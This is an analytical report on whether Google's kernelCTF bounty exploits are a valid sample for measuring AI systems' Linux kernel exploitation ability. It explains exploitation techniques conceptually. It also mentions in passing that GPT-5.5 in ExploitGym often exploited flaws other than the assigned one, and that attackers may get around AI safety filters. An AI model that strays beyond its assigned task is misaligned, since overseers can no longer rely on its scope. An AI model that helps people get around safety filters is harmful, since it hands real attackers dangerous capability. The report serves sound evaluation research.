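# Whether Bounty-Program Kernel Exploits Represent Real-World Attacker Capability

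## What a kernel exploit is and who uses one

A kernel exploit is a program that uses a flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, to gain privileges it should not have. Linux is the kernel of most servers and every Android phone, so a working exploit against it is worth money to very different people. Spyware companies build such exploits into products for governments. Criminals use them to take full control of servers they have already partly compromised. Google has paid outside researchers for them since 2020 to measure and improve the kernel's defences, and has run the scheme under the name kernelCTF since 2023. The exploits these researchers publish are now also used to test AI systems. How much anyone can learn about real attacks from such tests depends on how closely the researchers' exploits resemble those that spyware companies, states and criminals use.

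### What the kernel controls

The kernel gives programs memory, operates the hardware, and tracks which user each program runs for and what that user may do. The processor separates the kernel from other software by running ordinary programs at a restricted level, called "ring 3" on PC processors, and the kernel at the unrestricted "ring 0". An attacker who exploits an ordinary program gets control of only that program. *PrimSynth* (2026), a paper on an AI tool for building kernel exploits, points out that a kernel exploit breaks the barrier between the two levels, which gives the attacker access to the whole system.

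The kernel enforces most other protections on a computer. It blocks one phone app from reading another's messages, and it enforces file permissions and sandboxes, the restricted environments in which browsers and apps run. Security software that watches for intruders also gets much of its information from the kernel. Whoever controls the kernel can switch these checks off or feed them false information. Going from an ordinary account or app to full control of the machine is called local privilege escalation. On Linux, the account with full control is called "root".

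### From a flaw to full control

Turning a flaw into an attack takes further work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of exploitation tasks for AI systems, describes how an attacker starts with something small, such as a few bytes written past the end of a buffer, and uses it to gain increasingly powerful capabilities. Each of these limited capabilities is called a primitive. Examples include the ability to read kernel memory and the ability to write to it.

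The classic privilege escalation starts with memory corruption, where a mistake in the code lets a program damage data the kernel depends on. A common variety is the use-after-free. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previously unpatched flaws that attackers used in 2025, lists it among the top ways into browsers and operating-system kernels. The kernel constantly sets aside small pieces of memory to describe things such as open files, network connections and running programs. For many of these objects, it counts the references to each one and frees the memory for other uses when the count reaches zero. If the count is too low, the kernel frees the object too early, while some part of the kernel still holds the old address.

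In *An analysis of current and potential security mitigations*, Jann Horn (2021) examined a real bug in the Linux code for terminals. The affected terminals have two ends, and the code could lock one end while changing data that belonged to the other. Two simultaneous requests could therefore both subtract from the same count. The fix changed only two lines, but Horn used the bug to completely compromise a Debian Linux system.

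On its own, a stale address usually causes a crash or has no effect. To exploit it, the attacker has to control what replaces the freed object. The attacker's program makes ordinary requests that cause the kernel to store data the attacker chose, usually many times, until some of it lands in the freed space. When the kernel next follows the old address, it treats the attacker's data as the original object. If that object held the address of a buffer, the attacker now chooses that address. This gives the attacker a read primitive if the kernel copies from the buffer, or a write primitive if the kernel copies into it.

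An attacker who can write to kernel memory gains little without knowing where things are in it. Linux has a mitigation (a defence that makes flaws harder to exploit without removing them) called KASLR, which places the kernel at a random memory address at each start. Many exploits therefore also need an address leak, a way to make the kernel reveal one of its addresses, from which the attacker can work out others. Sometimes the same flaw provides the leak, and sometimes the attacker needs a second one. The difficulty depends on the system. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) notes that on Windows an ordinary program can get the necessary addresses from the system itself, so a write primitive is enough.

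With a write primitive and the right address, the attacker can change the kernel's record of which user is running the attacking program to root. The attacker can also finish by hijacking the control flow, which means making the kernel run instructions in an order the attacker chose. Either way, each stage depends on the one before it, and a mistake at any point can crash the machine. Horn's exploit deliberately causes a crash in one thread of execution and uses it as a signal that the object is gone. Horn calls this method gross and unreliable but says it mostly works.

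A single flaw often provides only some of what an attacker needs to gain higher privileges. In September 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added three Linux kernel flaws to its list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) lists their effects as disclosing memory, modifying memory and denial of service (putting the machine out of action).

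A logic flaw can make nearly all of this unnecessary. The kernel's own data stay intact and its code runs as written, but the code permits something it should forbid. The best-known recent case is Copy Fail, which became public on April 29, 2026. Linux keeps copies of recently read files in memory to avoid rereading them from disk. CERT Coordination Center's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) explains that a mistake in a cryptographic interface let any user change the memory copy of any file they could read, four bytes at a time. Some of those files are programs that run as root no matter who starts them, so altering the copy of one gives the attacker root. The file on disk never changes, so tools that check files for tampering can miss the attack.

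Exploiting Copy Fail requires no race between simultaneous requests and no freed object. It also requires no kernel address, so KASLR is irrelevant. A 732-byte script could get root on many Linux distributions released since 2017. Exploits for memory corruption usually have to be tailored much more closely to a particular kernel, so the two kinds of flaw can require very different amounts of skill to exploit.

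### Why the attacker is usually inside already

Horn's exploit and the Copy Fail script both have to run on the target machine, as kernel exploits normally do, because most of the kernel's code answers requests from local programs and only a small part handles data arriving from a network. Flaws that an outsider can exploit over a network used to be very rare finds. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, had never found a remotely exploitable heap overflow in the Linux kernel before using the company's AI model Claude, which found several. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes him as saying that finding one is "very, very, very hard to do".

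Remote kernel exploits are probably becoming less rare. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) covers a use-after-free bug in the Linux code that sets up network connections. Anthropic's model wrote an exploit for it that gives a remote attacker root access without a password or account. Attackers usually have to get into a machine before they can take over its kernel, but an exploit like this does both in one step. It works on servers that accept multipath TCP, a feature that lets one connection use several network paths. The kernel's security team scored the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, Amazon, Oracle and SUSE gave it between 5.9 and 8.1.

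Attackers usually use a kernel exploit after other exploits, in a sequence called an exploit chain. On a phone, the chain often starts in the browser. Charrier and colleagues describe a chain used in real attacks on Android. It exploited a flaw in Chrome's renderer, the heavily restricted part that processes web pages, then a flaw in a graphics library that gave access to Chrome's less restricted graphics process, and finally a flaw in the Linux kernel's handling of timers. Without the kernel exploit, the attackers would have remained confined to part of the browser.

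An attack can also start from a malicious app instead of the browser. On Android, even an attacker with root is restricted by SELinux, a further set of rules that limits what each program may do. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), which had AI agents write Android kernel exploits, therefore counted an exploit as a success only if it started from an ordinary app, obtained root and stopped SELinux from enforcing its rules.

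Attackers can do some spying without a kernel exploit. Charrier and colleagues analysed image files that attackers had apparently sent over WhatsApp to owners of Samsung phones. One flaw in Samsung's image-reading code gave the attackers control of a system service that already had access to every picture and video on the phone, so they didn't need a kernel exploit to reach those files.

An attacker might get into a server with a stolen password or through a hole in a web application, which typically gives them an account with few privileges. A kernel exploit is one way to gain more privileges from there, but there are others. In an attack on SonicWall remote-access appliances that Charrier and colleagues analyzed, the attackers got in through the web application and reached root through a badly protected management service, without exploiting the kernel.

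Containers make the kernel a more attractive target. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other containers, and cloud companies run many of them on one machine. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let an attacker escape one container and reach the host or other customers' containers. Microsoft gave this warning about Copy Fail, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft warns of high-severity Linux privilege escalation flaw*. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hardware keeps its memory separate from the host's. An attacker who uses Copy Fail inside a virtual machine takes control of that virtual machine but, as the CERT Coordination Center points out, cannot use the flaw to get out of it.

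### Who uses kernel exploits

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is public, and an n-day is one that they exploit afterwards, on machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Definitions of a zero-day vary. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls any previously undiscovered flaw a zero-day, whether or not anyone has attacked with it. Charrier and colleagues require malicious use "in the wild", meaning in a real attack and not in research or a contest. Their stricter definition, which excludes flaws that researchers find and report before anyone abuses them, is more useful for comparing researchers with attackers.

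Four groups of exploit users matter for the comparison. Bounty researchers want a demonstration that works on the sponsor's machine and earns the reward. A team at Seoul National University received $92,337 from kernelCTF for obtaining root through a flaw named Bad Epoll, as gHale (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell governments spyware and the exploits that install it, want a dependable component that gets the spyware past a phone's sandbox without the owner noticing.

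State groups want lasting, quiet access to the networks they spy on, and a kernel exploit helps them when their initial access is too limited. For criminals seeking money, a kernel exploit is an easy way to turn a low-privilege account on a server into control of that server.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, of which 39 were in operating systems, a category that includes much more than kernels. For the first time since Google began counting, they attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Just over half of the zero-days they attributed to the state groups were in security appliances and network edge devices, such as routers. Criminals accounted for nine, many of them in business software.

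These figures cover only detected and disclosed cases, and surveillance vendors work hard to avoid detection. The groups also overlap, because the vendors' customers are governments and one Russian group in the same review has carried out both espionage and crime for profit. Still, the figures suggest that not every serious attacker is after a Linux kernel exploit. The vendors, who specialise in phones, have the most obvious and regular need for one.

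### Why the question matters now

AI developers test exploitation, among other skills, to learn how much their systems could help an attacker. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 193 concern the Linux kernel. These come from kernelCTF and from syzbot, an automated Google system that searches for kernel flaws. The AI system receives an input that triggers a known flaw and has to develop it into a working exploit. Wang and colleagues say this ability helps defenders judge which flaws are urgent but can also lower the expertise an attacker needs.

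People worry about the second possibility. Charrier and colleagues expect attackers to use AI to find flaws and write exploits faster. Carlini and colleagues think that defenders will gain more in the long run but that attackers could have the advantage in the short term. The threat models behind these concerns, which describe who might do harm and how, involve spyware vendors, states and criminals, but the kernelCTF tasks come from the bounty researchers.

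Developers would like to use the scores to measure uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than without it. Shehada and Qian give a reason for caution. They note that earlier tests mostly used Linux virtual machines, often gave the AI system an input that already triggered the flaw, and switched off defences such as KASLR. Someone attacking a phone through an Android app has to find out whether the flaw exists in that phone's kernel, work out how to trigger it from inside the app's sandbox, and get past defences that are all switched on.

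## What it would mean for bounty exploits to represent attackers

Shehada and Qian doubt whether success in a virtual machine carries over to a phone. This is a question of external validity, which is whether a finding still holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard definition to AI and recommends treating a single study as evidence about one particular set-up. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define the related idea of construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure, in this case skill at exploiting kernels.

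*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) follows educational testing in holding that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of test scores rather than to the test itself. Google could learn a lot from kernelCTF about how well Linux's defences work, even if the results revealed little about spyware. So whether bounty exploits "represent" attackers depends on what someone wants to conclude from them. People who use them to judge AI systems rely on up to three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

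### Sample, skill and consequence

The sample claim is that bounty exploits resemble attackers' exploits in the code they attack, the type of flaw they use and the defences they face. The source of a test's tasks can greatly affect what its scores predict. Bean and colleagues give the example of an AI maths test that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the scores would not predict how an AI system handles larger numbers.

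Wang and colleagues did not draw ExploitGym's kernel tasks from a list of real attacks. One of their two sources was syzbot, from which they took only serious memory-safety bugs and data races (errors in the timing of simultaneous operations) on the type of processor found in PCs and most servers. Most phones use another type. A logic flaw like Copy Fail would not have qualified either.

The skill claim is that anyone who can write bounty exploits can write the exploits attackers use, and vice versa, even if the samples differ. Some skill very likely carries over, since bounty researchers and attackers both have to do things like control what replaces a freed object. But memory-corruption exploits have to be tailored to a particular kernel, so it's unclear how much carries over.

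The consequence claim is that attackers are held back by lacking the skill the test measures. A stage of an attack that is a significant hurdle is called a bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) looked for bottlenecks by combining detailed records of past attacks with experts' estimates of the resources each stage required. It distinguishes help that lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks from help that makes attacks faster or more numerous. A spyware company full of experts could still benefit from the second kind if it has more work than its staff can do.

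### How the claims come apart

The sample claim can be true even if the skill claim is false. A test could be built entirely from flaws that spyware companies have used, on the same phones with the same defences. If it worked like ExploitGym, the AI system would get the triggering input, a written description of the flaw, and a way to reset the machine after every crash. The system could do well with this help and still be unable to do the attacker's job, because an attacker may have to find the trigger alone and may get only one try before the victim notices.

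Skill can also carry over to flaws outside the sample. ExploitGym hides a secret value on each machine, and an AI system can reach it only by breaking in. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 obtained the value in 210 of the 898 tasks, but in 90 of those 210 it didn't use the flaw it was given. Usually the AI system had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided that the given flaw was unexploitable and looked for another. This is some evidence that skill carries over, although the AI system was still working on the same machine.

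The skill claim can hold without the consequence claim. For example, a criminal might have an ordinary account on a server that is still vulnerable to Copy Fail. An AI system that can write difficult memory-corruption exploits could surely exploit this flaw too, but its skill adds very little because the criminal can download a working script.

The consequence claim can also be true when the sample claim is false. Suppose a spyware company attacks only phone drivers, has customers waiting, and can't hire enough exploit writers. If the bounty tasks contain no phone drivers, the sample claim is false for this company, but the consequence claim is still true because a shortage of exploit-writing skill limits the company. How worrying a high bounty score is then depends on whether the skill transfers to phone drivers.

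### What a score implies about attackers' targets

The sample claim matters because of some simple arithmetic. Divide the kernels and drivers that attackers go after into kinds. An AI system's overall success rate against attackers' targets is then a weighted sum:

overall success = (share of kind 1 × success on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × success on kind 2) + …

The shares add up to 100%. A benchmark's headline score is also a weighted sum, but it uses the benchmark's shares instead of the attackers'. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that choosing the weights amounts to choosing which distribution of problems to average over. This choice can change which AI system scores higher. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved more ExploitGym tasks than GPT-5.5 overall (157 to 120), but GPT-5.5 solved more of the kernel tasks (22 to 12).

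If the test leaves out a kind of target, one of the success rates in the sum is unknown. The economist Charles Manski studies the same problem in surveys where some people don't answer. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he starts from what the data can establish without assuming anything about the missing answers, which is usually a range rather than a single number.

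Here is an invented example. Suppose that 30% of attackers' targets are of the kind a bounty test covers, that an AI system succeeds on 60% of those, and that nobody knows how it would do on the rest. The tested kind contributes 30% × 60% = 18%. If the AI system fails on everything else, its overall success rate is 18%. If it succeeds on everything else, the rate is 18% + 70% = 88%. The range is 70 percentage points wide because 70% of the targets are untested. (Even the 18% assumes that the AI system does as well in real attacks on the tested kind as it did in the test.)

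Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the 60% more precise without narrowing the range. Testing a new kind of task would narrow it. If a second test covered another 40% of attackers' targets and the AI system succeeded on 10% of them, the range would shrink to between 22% and 52%.

The other way to narrow the range is to assume something about skill transfer. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the result. For the invented example, this gives:

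| Assumption about the untested 70% of targets | Success on them | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 18–88% |
| The AI system does no better than on the tested kind | 0–60% | 18–60% |
| It does no better, but at least half as well | 30–60% | 39–60% |
| It does exactly as well | 60% | 60% |

People who quote a bounty score as the success rate against attackers' targets are relying on the assumption in the last row, usually without saying so. Manski calls the corresponding assumption about surveys "missing at random" and thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Stronger assumptions generally give more precise but less credible answers. Even the assumption in the second row could be wrong, since badly written drivers might be easier to exploit than the code in the test.

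The weighted sum also treats the shares as fixed, but attackers choose their targets. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the cost of each stage of an attack. If an AI system is very good at exploiting one kind of target, attackers might switch to that kind of target, and its share would rise. A low weighted sum could therefore understate how much the AI system helps attackers.

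### Evidence about skill transfer

One way to check the skill claim is to test several AI systems on both kinds of task and see whether those that do well on one also do well on the other. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recommends a check like this before assuming that ability on one benchmark transfers to a dissimilar one. Among the pairs of similar tests it compares, estimated ability correlated at 0.99 between an easier and a harder set of science questions, and at 0.80 between two years of the same maths contest.

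There are signs of transfer between broader fields too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment that used records of AI systems' work in one field to predict their ability in another. Records of coding work predicted cybersecurity ability well, and vice versa. Records of maths and science work predicted cybersecurity ability no better than a simple baseline. This makes some transfer between server and phone exploits more plausible, but "cybersecurity" is a much broader category than either.

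In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models 23 cybersecurity tasks, mostly questions about security knowledge and analysis. A single underlying factor accounted for 95.25% of the variation in scores. Yet in two cases, the models ranked quite differently on a pair of tasks with nearly the same content, largely because the tasks had different scoring rules. So if AI systems ranked differently on phones than on servers, different scoring rules might be the reason.

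A strong correlation between bounty results and phone results would not by itself give the success rate on phones, which the weighted sum needs. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures collected in the same way. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Similarly, a bounty test might correctly show which AI system is best at phone exploits without showing whether any of them can write one.

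Testing AI systems on phones would supply that rate but might not explain it. Boyarsky and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with trials of small loans in six countries, which they use to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia. Their model has nine features of the lending environment that could matter, but six countries allow only five independent comparisons. Adding more borrowers in the same countries would not separate the effects of those features. A phone differs from a test server in its code, its defences and the attacker's starting point all at once, so a lower score on phones would not by itself show which difference caused it.

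### From solved tasks to dangerous help

The three claims are part of a longer argument that people often leave implicit. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, spell out a similar argument for the opposite conclusion, that an AI system is safe because it does badly on cybersecurity tasks. They start from a particular attacker, method and target, choose tasks to stand in for the attack, and state as a separate claim that those tasks are representative. The argument that a high score means danger could run as follows:

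1. The AI system solved the bounty tasks by working out how to exploit the flaws, without copying a published exploit or taking a shortcut.
2. Either the tasks resemble the exploits that attackers need (the sample claim), or the skill carries over to exploits that differ from them (the skill claim).
3. The AI system or the attacker can do whatever the test supplied or left out, such as finding the flaw, making the exploit reliable and hard to detect, and fitting it into an exploit chain.
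4. Attackers have too little of this skill, and the shortage holds them back (the consequence claim).
5. Attackers can get this AI system, or an equally capable one, to do the work for them.
6. The additional attacks would cause serious harm even after defenders respond, including with AI of their own.

Therefore, the AI system gives dangerous help to attackers.

Test designers can do a lot to support the first premise. Wang and colleagues had other AI systems read the record of each apparent success and reject any that relied on a different flaw or a known public exploit. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes tests on flaws with no public solutions, which makes copying harder.

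The earlier a test stops, the more the argument depends on the third premise. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* describes a benchmark that stops at five primitives, so most of the steps from there to a usable attack are untested. ExploitGym goes as far as running code with forbidden privileges, but it doesn't test whether an exploit would go unnoticed on someone's phone.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends partly on the AI companies. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with safeguards switched off. When they switched OpenAI's default filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts under ordinary prompting. Access can therefore matter a great deal, although attackers may find ways around filters or use AI systems without them.

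The sixth premise needs information that no exploitation test contains. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates harm from the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An exploitation score bears most directly on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate how benchmark scores would affect all four, and the experts disagreed much more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about the chances of success. The paper advises against using its exact figures to make decisions.

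The premises also have to be true of the same attackers. Reynolds points out that two well-supported steps don't make a well-supported argument if they concern different things, even when both use the same words. Suppose the second premise is true of criminals who attack Linux servers but not of spyware companies that attack phones, while the fourth is true of the spyware companies but not of the criminals. The argument then fails for both groups. It is safest to check the argument separately for each kind of attacker and target.

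Goemans and colleagues' argument from low scores can hold even if bounty tasks don't closely match real attacks. If the tasks are easier than real attacks, an AI system that fails them even when its developers do their best to make it succeed would probably fail in a real attack too. Success on them is weaker evidence of danger. But even if bounty scores don't show that a system is dangerous, better evidence from elsewhere might. Shehada and Qian's tests on Android, for example, measure phone exploitation directly, so they don't depend on whether skill at bounty tasks transfers to phones.

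## How Google's kernelCTF selects the exploits it collects

The share of each kind of target in a benchmark built from kernelCTF depends on which exploits researchers chose to write and Google agreed to pay for. The program's rules favour some exploits over others.

"CTF" stands for "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which players prove they broke in by producing a hidden piece of text, the flag. The program's predecessor, kCTF, began as a system for hosting such contests on Kubernetes, software that manages containers. In 2020 Google made kCTF part of its bounty program so that researchers could test the Linux kernel and Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), the company's container service.

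Vela (2021) announced in *Paying Leets and Sweets for Linux Kernel privescs and k8s escapes* that Google would triple its rewards for three months. An exploit for a patched flaw would earn $31,337, and one that used an unpatched flaw or a new technique would earn $50,337. The maximum rose to about $91,000 in February 2022 and $133,000 that August.

The February increase came with two $20,000 bonuses (Google, 2022). One was for exploits that work without user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an ordinary program administrator powers inside an isolated environment. Containers often can't use that feature, so an exploit that depends on it is less of a threat to them. The other bonus was for new techniques. Until then, every submission had used the kernel's message queues to get information out of the kernel. Researchers evidently copy what works, so the exploits in the collection are not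 independent of one another.

Google renamed the program kernelCTF in 2023 and shifted its focus from GKE to the latest stable kernel and its own experimental mitigations. By then it had paid out $1.8 million and collected 42 exploits.

### What a researcher has to do

*I Missed One TLB Shootdown* (Anand, 2026) describes an attempt from the researcher's side. Google starts an exact build of the kernel in a virtual machine and runs the researcher's program there as an ordinary user, inside a sandbox. The flag is outside the sandbox, where only root can read it. The contest covers only the virtual machine's kernel, so Anand did not have to break out of the virtual machine and did not attack Google's own computers.

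The process is longer for a flaw that has no patch yet. Under an early version of the rules, written when Linux 6.1 was the latest long-term kernel, the researcher first sends Google the flag and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exploit. The fingerprint doesn't reveal how the exploit works, but the researcher can use it later to prove that the exploit existed when the flag was submitted. The researcher then has seven days to report the flaw to the kernel's security team, and sends Google the details once a fix is out.

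Those early rules offered three targets:

| Target | Kernel | Which exploits qualified |
|---|---|---|
| LTS | The newest long-term support version, replaced every two to four weeks on average | The first for each kernel version |
| COS | The kernel of Container-Optimized OS, Google's cloud system, which GKE also uses | The first for each version, with an exception for zero-days that also won on the LTS target |
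| Mitigation | Linux 6.1.55 with Google's experimental mitigations, rarely replaced | Those that clearly defeated a mitigation and worked in at least 70% of runs |

An exploit for the LTS target earned a base reward of $21,337. Google added $10,000 if it worked in at least 90% of runs, $20,000 if it did not need user namespaces, and $20,000 if the flaw was a zero-day, which here means undisclosed and unpatched in the main Linux code. Success on the COS target could add as much as $21,000. These amounts total $92,337, which is what the Seoul National University team received for Bad Epoll.

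Google has since narrowed what it pays for. Zero Day Engineering's *Linux Kernel — Acronyms and Terms Glossary*, a guide for kernel researchers that covers flaws from 2026, describes the LTS target as the only one for which Google still pays. Google no longer pays for exploits of the COS kernel and has retired the mitigation target. User namespaces are off on the LTS target. Google still offers a separate reward for new techniques.

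The change to COS is probably recent. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes a $10,500 reward for a flaw that the company found in the kernel's network filtering code in March 2026. The early rules set the same reward for a COS exploit that needed user namespaces or io_uring, a feature that lets programs send the kernel many read and write requests at once.

### The race to be first

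Google rewards each flaw only once per target. On the LTS target, it also rewards only one exploit per kernel version. Anand captured a flag in September 2026, but an earlier submission had already filled the only slot for that version.

Attackers have no reason to avoid a flaw just because someone else has used it. A flaw that works against many victims may appear in hundreds of attacks, but kernelCTF will reward exploits of it only a few times. The collection is therefore probably more varied than the exploits attackers use, and it doesn't show which flaws they use most.

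The rule also discourages second solutions to the same flaw. PT SWARM's *Kernel-hack-drill and a new approach to exploiting CVE-2024-50264 in the Linux kernel* describes a researcher who was working on a flaw that another team exploited for kernelCTF. The other team's patch broke the researcher's exploit. The researcher thought the winning method looked very complicated and pursued other ideas on an Ubuntu kernel instead. An attacker needs only the easiest method that works, so a single published exploit can make a flaw look harder to exploit than it is. A new technique can still earn a reward for a flaw that has already been exploited, but a method that is only simpler may not qualify.

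Researchers don't have to find the flaw themselves. Developers often fix a flaw in the main Linux code before the fix reaches the long-term support (LTS) version on Google's server, and anyone can study the fix in the meantime. The fix for the flaw Anand used was public, and so was a program that triggered the flaw. Under the early rules, an n-day exploit that earned the reliability and user-namespace bonuses paid $51,337, or 72% of what a zero-day exploit with the same bonuses would have earned on the LTS target.

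Counting n-days makes the collection more like the work of attackers who wait for a patch and then exploit machines that lack it, and less like the work of those who find their own zero-days. But n-days on the LTS target have to be recent, because Google replaces the kernel every few weeks. A criminal could use a two-year-old flaw against an unpatched server, but it would not work on this target. The mitigation target left more room for older flaws because Google seldom updated its kernel.

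kernelCTF also rewards speed. According to Zero Day Engineering, each new kernel version becomes available at a fixed time and the first valid capture wins. This favours flaws that researchers can exploit quickly and teams that have prepared in advance. Some teams avoid part of the work of adapting an exploit by using kernelXDK, a toolkit that looks up where things are in each target kernel. Attackers who exploit n-days also have to hurry, but a spyware company with a zero-day that nobody else knows about can spend months perfecting its exploit.

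The early rules let researchers skip defeating KASLR, which real attackers usually can't do. If an exploit couldn't defeat it, Google would supply the kernel's address, and the researcher lost only the reliability bonus. According to Zero Day Engineering, the later rules require exploits to defeat KASLR without such help. Early submissions may have relied on the supplied address, so they can't all be assumed to be complete attacks.

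### Switching off the most productive targets

In the year before the program became kernelCTF, 60% of submissions exploited io_uring, and Google paid about $1 million for them. Every submission that got past Google's experimental mitigations also used an io_uring flaw. Google responded by restricting io_uring in its own products, and its early kernelCTF rules disabled it on the LTS target.

The same rules disabled nftables, part of Linux's firewall, from Linux 6.6 onwards. Zero Day Engineering calls nftables historically the top part of the kernel to attack, and the LTS target no longer contains it. Disabling these components pushed researchers to other parts of the kernel. The glossary now ranks the kernel's code for encrypting network connections first among the places with confirmed flaws. It also covers flaws in local sockets (which programs on the same machine use to communicate), the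 cryptographic interface and timers. Use-after-free bugs are the most common type.

Two prominent winners of 2026 came from other long-established parts of the kernel. Bad Epoll is in the code that lets a program wait for activity on many files at once. GhostLock is in the code that stops an urgent task from waiting too long for a lock held by a less urgent one. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (2026) traces GhostLock to a cleanup function that worked correctly only when a thread cleaned up after itself. When one thread cleaned up for another, the function cleared the wrong thread's record, and the kernel kept the address of memory that was no longer in use. The mistake had been in the kernel since 2011.

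These shifts matter to anyone who uses the collection as a sample of attackers' targets. After Google removes a component from its test machine, attackers can still exploit it wherever it is enabled. Suppose an AI system succeeds on 80% of io_uring tasks and 20% of all others. On a benchmark with the 60% io_uring share of 2022 and 2023, it would score (60% × 80%) + (40% × 20%) = 56%. The same system, equally useful to attackers, would score 20% on a benchmark with no io_uring tasks.

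### Exploits that never enter

Google pays only after the researcher has published the exploit, and no sooner than 30 days after the flaw became public. Researchers can delay publication, but that also delays payment. This rules out anyone who wants to sell an exploit to a spyware company or keep using it in secret. Publication removes much of an exploit's value for spying because it shows defenders the method and often follows a fix. The collection therefore probably lacks many of the exploits most valuable to attackers. Nobody can tell how many are missing, because their owners keep them secret.

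The requirement to publish also affects how researchers write their exploits. In its *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide*, Google asks them to divide the code into named functions so that a reader can follow the attack from a short main function. The rules also require a written account of each step, including how the exploit turns one primitive into another. Attackers usually want code that is hard to read, since readable code helps defenders who capture it.

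In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the fixes for kernelCTF flaws and asked them to trigger the flaws. They chose kernelCTF partly because its published exploits and explanations let them check the agents' work. The AI models may have been trained on those explanations, but the cases came out between 2023 and 2025, so the researchers could also look at flaws disclosed after the models' training data ended.

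Google's targets are virtual machines with PC-type processors and no phone graphics processor or modem, so the collection can't include exploits for those parts' drivers, however often attackers exploit them. Some flaws in the collection may still affect phones, because phones and servers share upstream code. For example, gHale reports that Bad Epoll could affect the latest Android devices, though an exploit written for Google's server would need changes to work there.

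Other rules make the submissions more like attackers' exploits. Google pays extra for reliability, which matters to attackers because they may lose access to a machine if they crash it. The reduced-attack-surface bonus encourages researchers to find flaws they can exploit even where user namespaces are off. These bonuses and the zero-day bonus brought the reward on the LTS target to $71,337, more than three times the base amount. The GhostLock exploit needed no user namespaces, and Nebula Security measured it as 97% stable. The best-paid submissions are therefore probably closer to professional attack tools than the average submission is.

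### The experimental mitigations

The mitigation target was the part of kernelCTF that most directly served Google's own purpose. Google equipped it with defences that ordinary Linux kernels lacked or didn't switch on, and paid researchers to defeat them. An exploit had to get past the defence rather than avoid it. For example, if a mitigation protected against use-after-free bugs but not buffer overflows, an exploit based on an overflow earned nothing.

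The mitigations make it harder for an attacker to put data where a freed object used to be. This is normally easiest with an object of similar size, because the kernel keeps such objects together in pools. One mitigation splits each pool into several and distributes requests among them unpredictably, so the attacker's data often goes to a different pool from the freed object.

This defence depends on chance, so an exploit that ignores it will sometimes succeed. Google therefore counted the defence as beaten only if the exploit succeeded in at least 70% of runs.

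Attackers can try to get around separate pools with a "cross-cache" attack. They make the kernel free a whole page of memory from one pool and reuse it for another, so that two different kinds of object overlap. Google's kernel had a second mitigation, SLAB_VIRTUAL, which stopped this by keeping the pools' addresses separate. Zero Day Engineering notes that the LTS target lacks this protection, so cross-cache attacks still work there. A successful exploit on the LTS target therefore doesn't show whether it would work against SLAB_VIRTUAL.

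Researchers have defeated the mitigation target. KAIST's *One shot, Triple kill* (2023) presents the first submission to win on all three targets with a single flaw, which had already been patched. The team had to adapt its exploit to different kernel versions, settings and mitigations. Their success is useful evidence about how well exploitation skill carries over between Linux server kernels, though all three targets ran on the same kind of virtual hardware.

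### What AI is changing

Some submissions now come from AI systems. Nebusec, also known as Nebula Security, built a research system around large language models. The system had found more than 300 Linux kernel bugs by April 2026 and led to several kernelCTF wins. Nebusec's VEGA system found GhostLock.

People still contributed to some winning exploits developed with AI. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried well-known techniques without accounting for a kernel change that put the objects they depend on in separate pools. A human expert explained the problem and helped choose the methods for the winning exploit. A kernelCTF win therefore doesn't show how much of the work the AI system did alone.

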